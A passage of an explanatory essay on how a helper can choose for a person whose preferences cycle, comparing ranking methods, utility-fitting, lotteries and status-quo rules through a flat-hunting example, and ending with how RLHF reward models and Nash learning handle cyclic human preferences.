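The number of direct reversals therefore largely determines how many comparisons the unambiguous choice relation keeps. The transitive core also depends on how many cycles of three there are and whether they contain reversals. A cycle of three with no reversals removes three comparisons from the core. If one pair is already reversed, the cycle removes only the other two.

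The unambiguous choice relation keeps more comparisons than the transitive core, but it can contain a cycle when some choices are missing. No grocery shopper chose from every possible set of baskets, so a longer cycle could remain without any direct reversal. The unambiguous choice relation contained a cycle for 19% of the households, while the transitive core never did. The students chose from every set, so neither relation could contain a cycle for them.

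### When the gaps fall near the top

Bouacida and Martin ran their test partly in response to Rubinstein and Salant (2012) and Manzini and Mariotti (2014), who had argued that the unambiguous choice relation might leave many pairs unranked. Their results are good evidence against this, at least for the kinds of choices they tested. They expect worse results where someone manipulates how people see the options.

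A few gaps can still matter if they fall between the best options. Suppose a relation ranks four flats completely except for the best two. Both of those flats are unbeaten in all four sets that contain both. If only the worst two are unranked, the gap matters only in the set that contains just those two. A helper looking for the best of the four flats wouldn't notice a gap between the worst two, but couldn't use the relation to choose between the best two.

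The student data suggest that this is a real problem. On average, the plans in unranked pairs beat more plans than they lost to, so the gaps in the ranking tended to fall among the better plans. We would expect people to need help choosing among these, since hardly anyone needs advice to avoid a plan she never chooses.

Bernheim and Rangel would accept these gaps as a fair record of conflicting choices. Their relation always gives the helper at least one acceptable option if he knows what she would choose from the set in front of him, because that choice is always unbeaten. If several options are unbeaten, he needs some other reason to choose between them. He could fit a complete ranking to her choices, which would fill the gaps but might contradict answers she stands by.

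### Mistakes that never vary

Both relations detect only conflicts, so they miss a mistake that someone makes every time. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, give the example of a man deciding whether to drink. Drinking is worth 1 to him and being drunk is worth −2, so drinking leaves him at −1 and abstaining leaves him at 0. But when he decides, he treats his state of mind as fixed. A drink then seems to make him better off by 1 whether he expects to be sober (from 0 to 1) or drunk (from −2 to −1), so he always drinks and ends up at −1 instead of 0.

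His choices are consistent, so the unambiguous choice relation and the transitive core both rank drinking above abstaining. If he made the same mistake only half the time, the unambiguous choice relation would leave the two options unranked. It therefore protects him less when he makes the mistake every time.

Bernheim and Rangel allow for this by letting the planner exclude some choices from the evidence before working out the relation. The planner might exclude the man's choices because the man didn't take the effects of drinking into account. But those choices don't conflict, so the planner has to learn from other evidence what the man misunderstood. Dalton and Ghosal show that choices alone can sometimes reveal such a mistake, but only in special circumstances where we can observe the person in two different situations.

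Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that choices can't identify a person's well-being unless we make assumptions that are hard to test. This is his reply to critics who might prefer to set choices aside and estimate what actually makes people better off. He imagines someone who always shares a prize equally because keeping it all would make him feel guilty. That person might be happier if somebody else gave him the whole prize, with the money and no guilt. But we can't learn this from his choices, because choosing that arrangement would make him feel guilty too.

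This reply shows why a planner might defer to choices, but it doesn't make the man's drinking good for him. A better defence of these relations is that a helper can correct the evidence before applying them. Suppose the flat-hunter always picks A over B because she compares them on the agent's map, where their commutes look the same. Her answer never varies, so neither repeating the question nor using a partial ranking would expose the problem. If the helper learns that she couldn't see the 8-minute difference, he can discard her answer and ask again with the commutes in minutes.

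## Fitting a utility function to cyclic choices

A helper may want a complete ranking when two flats are unbeaten and only one can be leased. Any method that produces a complete ranking from a cycle has to treat some of the flat-hunter's choices as mistakes. Methods differ in which choices they treat this way, so they can recommend different flats from the same answers.

Suppose the helper has asked her to choose from each pair many times. She chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. Her usual choices form a cycle, but she is much less consistent about A and C than about the other two pairs.

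### Reversing the fewest choices

An obvious approach is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest of her choices. Voting theorists call this Kemeny's rule when they use it to combine several voters' rankings. Computer scientists represent the problem as a graph, with an arrow from the usual winner of each pair to the loser, weighted by the size of the majority. They look for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no loops, called a minimum feedback arc set. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, prove that the two problems are equivalent.

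If the flat-hunter answers each question once, the method ends in a three-way tie, because reversing any one answer turns the cycle into a ranking. Her percentages break the tie. The table assumes that she answers each question 100 times.

| Ranking, best first | Choices it contradicts, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 + 20 + 60 = 90 |
| C, A, B | 10 + 80 + 40 = 130 |
| A, C, B | 10 + 80 + 60 = 150 |
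| B, C, A | 90 + 20 + 40 = 150 |
| B, A, C | 90 + 20 + 60 = 170 |
| C, B, A | 90 + 80 + 40 = 210 |

The nearest ranking is A, B, C, which overrules her weakest preference, C over A.

This method works well when someone has many options and makes one odd choice. In Nishimura's example of a hundred numbered options, where the only odd preference is for 1 over 100, the transitive core leaves three options unbeaten. Reversing that preference removes every cycle and puts option 100 on top. Kemeny's rule also puts first any option that beats each of the others, such as the cheap flat D with the short commute. The main practical drawback is the amount of computation. Three flats have six possible rankings, but ten have more than 3.6 million, and no known method is fast for every large set.

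Contradicting the fewest choices makes sense if she has a ranking and is equally likely to slip on any question. Say she slips with probability e, below one half, and her slips are independent. A ranking that contradicts k of her N choices would then produce those choices with probability

$$e^{k}(1-e)^{N-k},$$

which is highest when k is smallest. But if her true ranking is A, B, C, she slips 10% of the time on the first question, 20% on the second and 60% on the third. Those rates are far from equal, and on the third question she would be wrong more often than right. The method still gives an answer, but the usual reason for trusting it has gone.

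### Counting the better options she passed over

When someone also chooses from larger sets, some mistakes look worse than others. Picking the worst of ten flats is a bigger mistake than picking the second best. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, therefore look for the ranking that is closest to a person's choices in terms of the welfare she loses. For any proposed ranking, they count how many options in each set rank above the one she chose. Their swaps index is the smallest average count that any ranking can achieve:

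$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{(S,x)} f(S,x)\times\big(\text{number of options in }S\text{ that }P\text{ ranks above }x\big).$$

Here P is a ranking, and f(S,x) is the share of all her recorded choices in which she chose x from the set S. When every set is a pair, the count is 1 for a choice that contradicts P and 0 otherwise, so the method is the same as reversing the fewest choices. The flat-hunter's index is 90/300, or 0.3.

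Apesteguia and Ballester applied the index to an earlier experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. The choices of 70 people fitted a ranking perfectly. Ordering the rest by the index gave nearly the same result as counting the choices that must be dropped to make each person consistent, with a correlation of 0.97. Some comparisons changed, though. One participant needed two choices dropped, but had passed over five better bundles in total when making them. Another made three inconsistent choices and passed over one better bundle each time. The index counts the first participant as less consistent.

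Counting positions is still a rough way to measure harm, because the second-best flat may be almost as good as the best or far worse. The index also depends on how often the helper asks each question. Suppose he asks about A and B 49 times, B and C 49 times, A and C once, and all three flats once. She always takes A over B and B over C, takes C over A, and takes B from the three. The ranking A, B, C requires only two swaps and any other ranking requires at least 49, so A ranks first on the index. But under the unambiguous choice relation, B is the only unbeaten flat, because she chose it from all three when A was also available.

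Apesteguia and Ballester use an example like this to show that their ranking can disagree with the unambiguous choice relation. Here the two disagree because of how often the helper asked each question. Asking about A and B 49 times gives him more evidence about that pair, but it doesn't weaken her preference for C over A. If he gives all four questions equal weight, the nearest ranking becomes B, C, A, with one swap, and both methods favour B. To keep his own habits from affecting the result, a helper should ask each question equally often or use percentages within each question.

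Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that their method recovers a person's true ranking if, for every pair of options, she chooses the better one more often than the worse one across all the sets that contain both. They show that several common models of mistakes meet this condition, including models where she sees each option's value with some random error, where she occasionally overlooks the best option, and where choosing carefully takes effort. Lu and Netzer extend the result to shopping decisions with infinitely many possible baskets, where only some models of behaviour meet a similar condition.

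However, all three kinds of mistake leave her choosing the better option more than half the time whenever she compares just two, so none of them can explain a cycle in which she really chooses A over B, B over C and C over A more than half the time. The theorem therefore gives a helper good reason to trust the nearest ranking when an apparent cycle is probably due to chance. For example, if he has asked about A and C only 20 times and she chose C 12 times (60%), she might still choose A slightly more often in the long run. But if the cycle would persist over hundreds of questions, some other kind of mistake must have caused it, or she isn't making a mistake at all.

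### Splitting the choices into a ranking and a cycle

Least squares uses the size of each majority to estimate how much better one flat is than another. Write m for the amount by which her percentage exceeds one half, so that m is 0.4 for A over B, 0.3 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. The method looks for scores s that make

$$(s_A-s_B-0.4)^2+(s_B-s_C-0.3)^2+(s_C-s_A-0.1)^2$$

as small as possible. When she has compared every pair equally often, each flat's score is the sum of its margins against the other flats, divided by the number of flats. A beats B by 0.4 and loses to C by 0.1, so

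$$s_A=\frac{0.4-0.1}{3}=0.100,\quad s_B=\frac{0.3-0.4}{3}=-0.033,\quad s_C=\frac{0.1-0.3}{3}=-0.067.$$

These scores rank the flats A, B, C, as before. Only the differences between the scores matter, so adding the same amount to all three would change nothing.

The scores don't reproduce her margins, and the part they miss has a simple form.

| Comparison | Margin | Difference in scores | Left over |
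|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| B over C | 0.300 | 0.033 | 0.267 |
| C over A | 0.100 | −0.167 | 0.267 |

The last column is a pure cycle, in which each flat beats the next by the same amount. Jiang and colleagues call this separation a Hodge decomposition. Any set of margins can be split in exactly one way into a part that comes from scores and a part made up of cycles. The squared margins in the two parts add up to the total of the original squared margins, so we can calculate how much of her behaviour each part accounts for. Her squared margins total 0.26, of which the cycle accounts for 0.213, or 82%.

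Jiang and colleagues recommend using the size of this leftover part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If it is small, the scores describe the choices well. If it is large, they see no reason to think the scores are more informative than the cycle, which may be a genuine feature of the person's judgements rather than an error. By that standard, the helper shouldn't trust the ranking A, B, C very much.

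He wouldn't get this warning from the swaps index. Someone who ranks the flats A, B, C but chooses against that ranking 30% of the time has the same index as the flat-hunter, 0.3. But she chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 30%, so only 11% of her squared margins is cyclic. That share is above zero even though her preferences have no cycle, because her margin for A over C is smaller than the sum of her margins for A over B and B over C.

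If the flat-hunter gave the same three answers every time, all three margins would be 0.5, all three scores would be zero, and the cycle would account for all of the margins. Least squares would then rate the flats as equally good, while counting reversals would give three rankings that fit equally well. Neither method gives the helper a favourite. If the flats really are equally good for her, she loses nothing whichever lease he signs, but if one of the three rankings is correct, he may well sign the wrong one.

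The main assumption behind least squares is that a bigger majority means a bigger difference in value. Suppose she chose D over A 55% of the time, D over B 55% of the time, and A over B every time. Her choices contain no cycle, and D beats both other flats. But D scores 0.033 and A scores 0.150, so least squares ranks A first. She might always choose A over B just because the comparison is easy, as it would be if A were the same flat at £5 less. The 100% would then reflect her certainty rather than a large difference in value.

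The helper also has to decide how to turn percentages into margins. Jiang and colleagues list several ways, including the logarithm of the odds, which stretches differences between percentages near 0 or 100. With log odds, the flat-hunter's ranking stays the same and the cyclic share falls to 77%. But if she chose A over B 99% of the time instead of 90%, B would rank just above C with plain margins and below C with log odds. The helper can't tell from her choices which scale measures value.

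With these assumptions, the method is fast even with many options and works when data for some pairs are missing. Jiang and colleagues also use it to separate inconsistency in loops of three from inconsistency in longer loops that no chain of three-way comparisons can explain. Loosely, they suggest that if nearly all the inconsistency is in loops of three, a ranking may be unreliable for options ranked close together but reliable for options ranked far apart. For example, food critics might disagree about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about caviar, foie gras and truffles, but agree that the second group is better.

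That interpretation needs checking when someone has compared every pair, because all inconsistency then reduces to loops of three options. In Nishimura's example, the only odd preference is between the lowest and highest numbers, so the unreliable comparison is between the options furthest apart. Least squares also gives options 99 and 100 the same score, because each beats 98 others, even though the person prefers 100 to 99.

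### Starting from a particular mistake

Neither method uses anything the helper knows about the flats. He knows that each 8 minutes cut from the commute costs £100 a month, and he may have an idea of what went wrong. Suppose she overlooks commute differences of 10 minutes or less, as she might when comparing flats on the agent's map. When she compares A with B, or B with C, she sees only that one flat is cheaper, so he can't learn from those choices how she would weigh 8 minutes against £100. She notices a difference in commute only when she chooses between A and C.

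If each minute of commuting is worth a constant £v a month to her, her choice of C over A means that

$$16v\ge 200,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\ge 12.50.$$

Eight minutes are then worth at least £100. C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, because in both cases she would save 8 minutes for £100. The helper should sign for C, or at least has no reason to prefer another flat. The resulting ranking, C, B, A, reverses two of her three usual answers and contradicts more of her choices than any other ranking in the first table.

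She chose C over A only 60% of the time, which might mean that v is barely above £12.50. At £13 a minute, for example, C would still be better than A, but by only £8 a month, so the helper would have less reason to worry about signing for the wrong flat.

The assumption of a constant value per minute matters as much as the assumed mistake. If the first few minutes saved are worth more to her than the next few, the helper can infer from her choice of C over A only that the two 8-minute steps are worth at least £200 together. The step from 40 to 32 minutes might be worth £150 and the step from 32 to 24 only £60, in which case B would be the best flat. Without assuming a constant value, the helper can still conclude that C is at least as good as A, but he can't choose between B and C.

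A different mistake gives the opposite ranking. Suppose she weighs small differences correctly but overreacts to large ones, because 16 minutes stands out on the page. Then her choices of A over B and B over C are reliable, and her choice of C over A is the mistake. Each of the two reliable choices implies that 8 minutes are worth at most £100 to her, so A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C.

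| Method | Ranking | What it assumes about her mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest reversals | A, B, C | She is equally likely to slip on any question, and is usually right |
| Least squares | A, B, C | Each margin measures a difference in value, plus an error of similar typical size for every pair |
| Overlooking small differences | C, B, A | She goes wrong only when commutes differ by 10 minutes or less |
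| Overreacting to large differences | A, B, C | She goes wrong only when commutes differ by more than 10 minutes |

The last two rows also assume a constant value per minute, and their rankings allow for ties.

A helper can build some outside knowledge into the first method by using a version of Apesteguia and Ballester's index that gives different pairs different weights. For example, the helper could count a contradiction as only a quarter as serious when the commutes are close. With one answer to each question, however, the rankings B, C, A and C, A, B would tie, since each contradicts one unreliable answer, and both would beat C, B, A, which contradicts two. Lower weights weaken the evidence that A is better than B, but they aren't evidence that B is better than A. The assumption about her value for a minute can provide that evidence, because it lets the helper use a choice between A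 and C to learn about B.

### What behaviour alone can't show

The helper couldn't learn which mistake she is making by watching her choose between the same flats, however many times she did it, because overlooking small differences and overreacting to large ones would both produce the cycle. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which is about machines that try to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

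They describe a person by her goals and her planner, which is whatever turns those goals into actions, including her skill, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any goals, some planner connects the two, because we can always choose one that ignores the goals and produces the observed behaviour. So even if the helper could predict every choice the flat-hunter would ever make, he couldn't deduce from those choices alone that she dislikes commuting.

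It is tempting to reply that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner together. They find that at least three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For the flat-hunter, they would be:

- She has no preferences and just behaves this way.
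- Her only goal is to make exactly the choices she makes.
- Her only goal is to avoid those choices, and she fails every time.

The second explanation resembles treating "A when the alternative is B" as a separate option, and it is no more use to the helper.

We can't even tell whether someone wants something or its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour. Suppose she always chooses flat A over B, B over C and A over C. We assume she ranks the flats A, B, C and chooses well, but she would behave identically if she ranked them C, B, A and always picked the worse one. The second description is only a few words longer, because it reverses both her goals and how she acts on them.

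These results depend on the programming language used to measure a program's length, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. They also argue that the explanations people find sensible are more complex than the absurd ones, but they call this a conjecture and support it mostly with examples. Neither step is needed for the basic point that anyone who infers goals from behaviour must make some assumption about how the two connect, which can't be learned from the behaviour alone.

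Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The usual one in machine learning is that people choose better options more often, with some random noise. A helper who relied on that assumption would misjudge what the flat-hunter wants if she kept making the same mistake, because he would count each repetition as further evidence of her preferences. If she always overlooks 8 minutes and chooses A over B 90% of the time, it would look to him like a strong preference for A.

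We make normative assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree about who is making a mistake. Hardly anyone would believe that a person who consistently picks the same flat secretly hates it. So the theorem doesn't rule out knowing what someone wants, but it does mean that a helper should state his normative assumptions and check whether people who know the person he is helping would accept them.

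### Choosing how to present the flats

A helper who wants her to make the final choice herself may only have to decide how to present the flats, but even this requires some knowledge of her mistakes. In the earlier example, she chose A when the agent quoted all rents by the month and B when he quoted them by the day. The helper can therefore get her to choose either flat without hiding or forbidding anything, but he doesn't know which would be better for her.

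Benkert and Netzer (2018), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, study when a planner can find this out from her choices under different frames. They conclude that it depends on how the frames affect her. Her choices reveal enough about her preferences and mistakes to identify the best frame under some models of behaviour but not others.

Choices could be enough in a simple case. Suppose a website shows two flats on its first page, and she always takes the one she prefers without looking further. If she has a ranking, the helper can vary which two flats appear first, learn her preference between every pair, and then put her highest-ranked flat on the first page. He can do this because he knows that the frame limits which flats she sees but doesn't affect how she compares them.

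With monthly and daily rents, he doesn't know which form misleads her. If daily rents make £100 a month look trivial, he should quote monthly rents and let her take A. If monthly rents make the saving look more important than she would find it in practice, he should quote daily rents and let her take B. Everything she has chosen fits both explanations. He could learn more precisely how her choices change by repeating the questions in both forms, but he still wouldn't know which form misleads her.

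In a press release on the science news service idw, Netzer said that researchers can't settle whether nudging in general makes sense until economics, psychology and neuroscience provide a consistent way to assess it. That seems too pessimistic when a helper has good evidence of one specific mistake. The helper doesn't need a complete theory of decision-making to see that someone who took £36 a day to be less than £1,000 a month was confused.

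### Evidence that could decide

The helper should next ask questions that she would answer differently depending on which mistake she made. He can start by telling her that B saves 8 minutes on each journey compared with A and costs £100 a month more. If she had overlooked the 8 minutes and values each minute saved per journey at more than £12.50 a month, she should now switch to B. If she says she knew about the 8 minutes and still prefers A, he should drop the idea that she overlooked them.

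He can also use imaginary flats to find out whether she weighs rent against time at all. With a 16-minute difference in commute, he can raise the difference in rent until she chooses the longer commute. If she would pay at most £208 a month extra for the shorter one, a minute is worth about £13 to her. With a 24-minute difference, she should pay up to about £312. If she does, the assumption of a constant value looks reasonable. If she takes the shorter commute whatever the rent, she is probably applying her 10-minute rule without weighing anything, and he can learn little from her choice of C over A about how much she values a minute.

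To test whether large differences mislead her, he can point out that C costs £2,400 a year more than A and ask her to compare them again. She could also try both journeys for a few days. If she finds the longer one much easier than she expected and changes to A, that is evidence of overreaction, while finding it as bad as she expected is evidence against it.

Her own explanation is also useful, particularly if she says "I hadn't noticed" or "8 minutes is nothing". But it can't settle on its own what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. The helper should ask in more than one way and give more weight to an explanation that stays the same.

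All this evidence still relies on a normative assumption, for instance that she is a better judge of a commute after trying it than after seeing it on a map. That assumption is modest, and she can accept or reject it herself. It is much easier to defend than the assumption that her least frequent choices must be wrong.

The tests may also show that she isn't making any of these mistakes. She may see every commute given in minutes, try the journeys, consider the yearly cost and still choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The helper can still calculate the nearest ranking, but he no longer has reason to think the choice it reverses was a mistake.

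## Choosing for someone who has no best option

Suppose the flat-hunter's preferences still form a cycle after all these tests. She is abroad and the helper has to sign a lease today, so he needs a way to choose that doesn't rely on a utility function. He can rule out the flats she likes less than every flat in the cycle and pick any of the rest. He can also draw lots, or leave her with the flat she already has.

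### The top cycle

The top cycle is the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside the group. A helper who uses it rules out the options outside the group and treats every member as permissible. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) mentions this as a common response to cycles in group decisions when the options can't be mixed.

If one flat beats all the others, as the cheap flat D did, the top cycle contains only that flat. With only A, B and C, the top cycle contains all three, and the helper learns nothing new. The rule can narrow a longer list. Say the agent adds flat F, which costs £1,200 and has a 45-minute commute. By her rule she would take any of A, B or C over F, so the helper drops F.

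The rule can also permit a flat that nobody should choose. Suppose flat E has the same 40-minute commute as A but costs £950, which is £50 more. She would never take E over A, but she would take E over B because E is cheaper and the commutes differ by only 8 minutes. E therefore belongs to the top cycle, and the rule permits it. The helper can avoid this by first removing any flat that is worse than another on one feature and no better on the other.

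A helper who relies only on the top cycle may also be left with far too many options. In Nishimura's example of a hundred numbered options, a single odd preference for 1 over 100 puts them all in one cycle. The top cycle then contains all hundred, whereas the transitive core leaves only three unbeaten.

### A number for each pair

A utility function gives a number to each option. In 1982 Peter Fishburn proposed giving a number to each pair instead. Write φ(x,y) for how strongly someone prefers x to y. Fishburn's utility is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping the two options only changes the sign. It is also bilinear, which means that the number for two lotteries is the average over what they might produce:

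$$\phi(p,q)=\sum_{x,y}p(x)\,q(y)\,\phi(x,y).$$

Here p(x) is the chance that lottery p gives option x, and q(y) is the chance that q gives y. She prefers p to q if the result is positive. Expected utility is the special case where φ(x,y) always equals u(x) − u(y), the difference between two scores. That restriction rules out cycles, and Fishburn's utility does not require it.

For the flat-hunter's strengths of preference, the helper can reuse her margins of 0.4 for A over B, 0.3 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. He can then look for a maximal lottery, a random choice that no flat beats on balance. Suppose the lottery gives A, B and C with chances a, b and c. No flat has an advantage over it if

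$$0.4b-0.1c=0,\qquad 0.3c-0.4a=0,\qquad 0.1a-0.3b=0.$$

The probabilities must also add up to 1, so the lottery gives A with probability 3/8, B with 1/8 and C with 1/2. The table compares each flat with this lottery.

| Flat | Against A (3/8) | Against B (1/8) | Against C (1/2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.0500 | −0.0500 | 0 |
| B | −0.1500 | 0 | +0.1500 | 0 |
| C | +0.0375 | −0.0375 | 0 | 0 |

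Each of the three flats ties with this lottery. Any other lottery over them also ties with it, because that lottery's total is an average of these zeros. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that any finite list has a lottery that no other lottery beats. If one flat beats all the others, it gets all the probability. The lottery also avoids the top cycle's mistake with flat E. If she gave the same answers every time, A, B and C would each get a probability of one third and E would get zero.

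C gets the largest share here, although the least-squares scores put it last. With three flats in a loop, each flat's share is proportional to the margin between the other two and doesn't measure how good the flat is. C's share therefore depends on how strongly she prefers A to B. If she became certain that A is better than B, that margin would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, and A's share would fall from 37.5% to 33.3%. This makes sense in a contest, where C is the reply to a stronger A because C beats A, but it is much harder to explain to a tenant.

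The helper also needs to check the numbers, since how often she chooses one option over another may not measure how strongly she prefers it. He can ask whether she would rather have B or a coin toss between A and C. The margins imply that she slightly prefers the coin toss, by 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.05. If she firmly prefers B, his odds are wrong.

### A defence of intransitive preference

Economists usually insist on transitivity because it guarantees a best option. Brandl and Brandt argue that weaker conditions are enough when people can choose mixtures as well as single options. Preferences must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in an option doesn't reverse a strict preference, and convex, meaning that mixing options preserves preferences between them. Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that such preferences always leave at least one unbeaten choice, even if they form cycles.

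Brandl and Brandt add that choosing this way is consistent in two respects. If a person chooses an option from a large set, she also chooses it from any smaller set that still contains it. If she chooses the same option from each of two sets, she also chooses it when the sets are combined and mixtures are allowed. They prove that a person's choices meet these two conditions exactly when they come from continuous and convex preferences. So the flat-hunter can choose consistently despite her cycle, provided that she is willing to choose a lottery.

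They also give two replies to the money pump. The first quotes Fishburn's complaint that it "applies transitive thinking", in the form of money, to intransitive preferences. This isn't very persuasive, because the flat-hunter does prefer more money to less, whatever she thinks about flats. The second reply is better. The pump works by offering her two flats at a time. If she could choose from all three flats and every mixture of them, she would take the maximal lottery and have no reason to exchange it.

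The defence depends on the flat-hunter's attitude to lotteries, though, and may not apply to her. For options drawn independently, Fishburn's utility coincides with regret theory, which did badly when Baillon and colleagues measured it person by person. Brandl and Brandt show that cyclic preferences can be orderly in this way, but they don't show that hers are.

### Drawing lots for one person

A draw is easiest to defend when it settles a conflict between people. If three friends draw lots for a flat, the two who lose can't complain that anyone's wishes counted for more. Only one person's wishes matter in the flat-hunter's case, so fairness between people is no reason to draw lots. If one flat is best for her and the helper can't tell which, he does better to sign for the one most likely to be best. If he thinks that the chances are 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C, signing for A gives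 her the best flat half the time, while the maximal lottery does so only about 36% of the time.

If no flat is best, a draw loses nothing by that standard, and it has some modest advantages. It keeps the helper's own tastes out of the decision. It is also hard for a landlord to influence because, as Brandl and Brandt note, nobody can manipulate the result by adding options very similar to existing ones. But a helper who wanted only to be impartial could remove flats like E and then give each flat in the top cycle an equal chance.

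Sometimes he can mix the options instead of picking one at random. Brandl and Brandt give an example in which 100 delegates choose between four proposals for dividing a nation's budget. The majority prefers A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10 and C to A by 10. The fourth proposal, D, beats B by 10 but loses to A and C by 80 each. D is in the top cycle because it beats B, but the maximal lottery gives it no weight. The lottery is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. The delegates can combine the proposals in those proportions, which gives education 25% of the budget, transport 26.7%, health 30% and the military 18.3%.

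The flat-hunter could likewise spend four and a half months of the year in A, six weeks in B and six months in C. But she would have to move twice, and Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their assumptions leave out such effects, where the value of one part of the mix depends on the others or falls as its share grows. Mixing over time suits small repeated choices better, such as where to have lunch.

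### Whether she already randomises

A random draw would be more attractive if she already liked to mix her choices. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (Fosgerau and Rehbeck, 2023) cites experiments in which people chose at random when they faced the same problem several times in a row, and others in which people chose mixtures of lotteries when they could.

They prove a result that bears on what her percentages mean. Suppose someone chooses from a fixed set, values each option in a way that depends on what else is in the set, and picks each with a probability proportional to the value she gives it. Any choice probabilities fit this description, so they add a condition called cyclic monotonicity. It implies, for instance, that improving one option while the rest stay the same never makes her less likely to pick it.

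They compare her with someone who gives each option a its own value $v_a$, and picks the probabilities $p_a$ that maximise

$$\sum_a v_a p_a-C(p).$$

The function C is a penalty that can make it worthwhile for her to spread her choices across the options. Fosgerau and Rehbeck prove that the two descriptions fit exactly the same behaviour. Cyclic monotonicity means the choice probabilities are the slopes of a convex (bowl-shaped) function, and a standard transformation of that function gives C.

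The theorem doesn't imply that every cycle is a ranking plus random noise. It covers random utility models, which add random errors to a utility function, but it also covers people who deliberately randomise. The proof also treats one set of options at a time, so the cost function may change from one set to the next. The flat-hunter could have a fixed value for each flat, with A highest, and still choose C over A 60% of the time if the cost of choosing A were high enough when C was the alternative, though that cost would still need to be explained.

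This result means that a helper can't tell from choice frequencies whether the person choosing values each flat differently depending on the alternatives, or has fixed values and likes to mix her choices. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest that, with further assumptions, response times or brain imaging might distinguish the two. The helper can simply ask her whether she would like to settle it by a random draw.

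### After the draw

Even if she agrees to the lottery, she may not like its result. Whichever flat is drawn, she usually chooses another over it. If she draws C, for example, she usually prefers B. Based on her percentages, she would agree to swap the drawn flat for the one she usually prefers to it about 74% of the time.

That reopens the money pump. The agent can sell her a swap from C to B for £10. B ties with a fresh draw, so adding a penny is enough to persuade her to trade B for one. She draws again, gets another flat, and usually pays again to improve on it. Brandl and Brandt's defence doesn't cover this, because it concerns her choice of a lottery, not what she does with the flat she draws. The draw protects her only if it is final. A helper should get her to agree to that beforehand, and shouldn't draw if she won't.

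### Keeping what she has

The helper can leave her with the flat she already has, which requires neither numbers nor chance. If she has reserved C and he does nothing, he hasn't overruled any of her choices on his own authority, and she pays no fees. But she may have ended up with C by accident or because of something the agent did. Bernheim and Rangel count a status-quo label as part of the frame, so under this rule the flat she gets depends on the frame.

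A default that she sets herself is better. Before she leaves, the helper can ask which flat he should take if he can't settle the matter. Her answer will conflict with one of her earlier choices, but she gives it knowing how he will use it. If she can't be reached and has reserved nothing, the rule doesn't apply, and he has to pick from the top cycle.

Applied without exception, the rule would also leave her in flat F, which she likes less than A, B or C. So the helper should move her to a flat in the top cycle if she isn't already in one, and otherwise leave her where she is. She prefers every flat in the top cycle to the one she is leaving, so she has no complaint about the move.

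An agent could still exploit this version by controlling which flats are available. Say she holds B, and only A and B are on the market. A beats B, so the helper pays to move her. Next, C replaces B on the market. C beats A, so he pays again. Then B replaces A, and he pays to move her back to B. The maximal lottery has the same weakness, because with two flats on offer it always gives her the one she usually prefers.

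The helper can stop this by remembering every flat he has seen, including those that have gone, when he works out the top cycle. In the example, he would move her from B to A and stop, because A, B and C would then form a loop that contains her flat. More generally, he would never move her back to a flat she had left. Each flat she moves to beats the one before it, and anything that beats a member of the top cycle is also a member. So if an old flat were in the top cycle, her current one would be too, and he would have no reason to move her.

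This rule is the most defensible for one person with one lease. Its main weakness is that two people with the same preferences can end up in different flats just because they started in different ones. That seems tolerable when nothing in their preferences favours one flat over another.

### Assistants that learn from comparisons

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, face a version of the helper's problem. They show people two responses to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model on many such answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first fit a reward model that gives each response a score r. The Bradley-Terry model then says that people choose x over y with probability

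$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}.$$

The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent a loop, because a score for each response is a utility function. If developers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 100 answers from the flat-hunter on each pair, it would rank the flats by how often she chose them, with A first (130 times), then B (90) and C (80). An assistant that maximised the score would always pick A, and the scores would not show that she usually prefers C to A.

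In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the scores with a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. They look for a policy, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each response, that no other policy beats. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each offer a response and the preferred one wins, and it is also a maximal lottery over responses. In practice they add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which makes the equilibrium unique.

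They illustrate it with three types of people and three responses. The first type prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent between the other pairs. The group's preferences form a cycle, although no individual's do. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a reward model gives response 1 the highest score, and an assistant trained on that model always gives response 1. The Nash policy gives responses 1 and 2 with probability 35% each and response 3 with probability 30%. If the first type became slightly more common than the others, the reward-trained assistant would always give response 2 instead, while the Nash policy would barely change.

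### Models that can represent a loop

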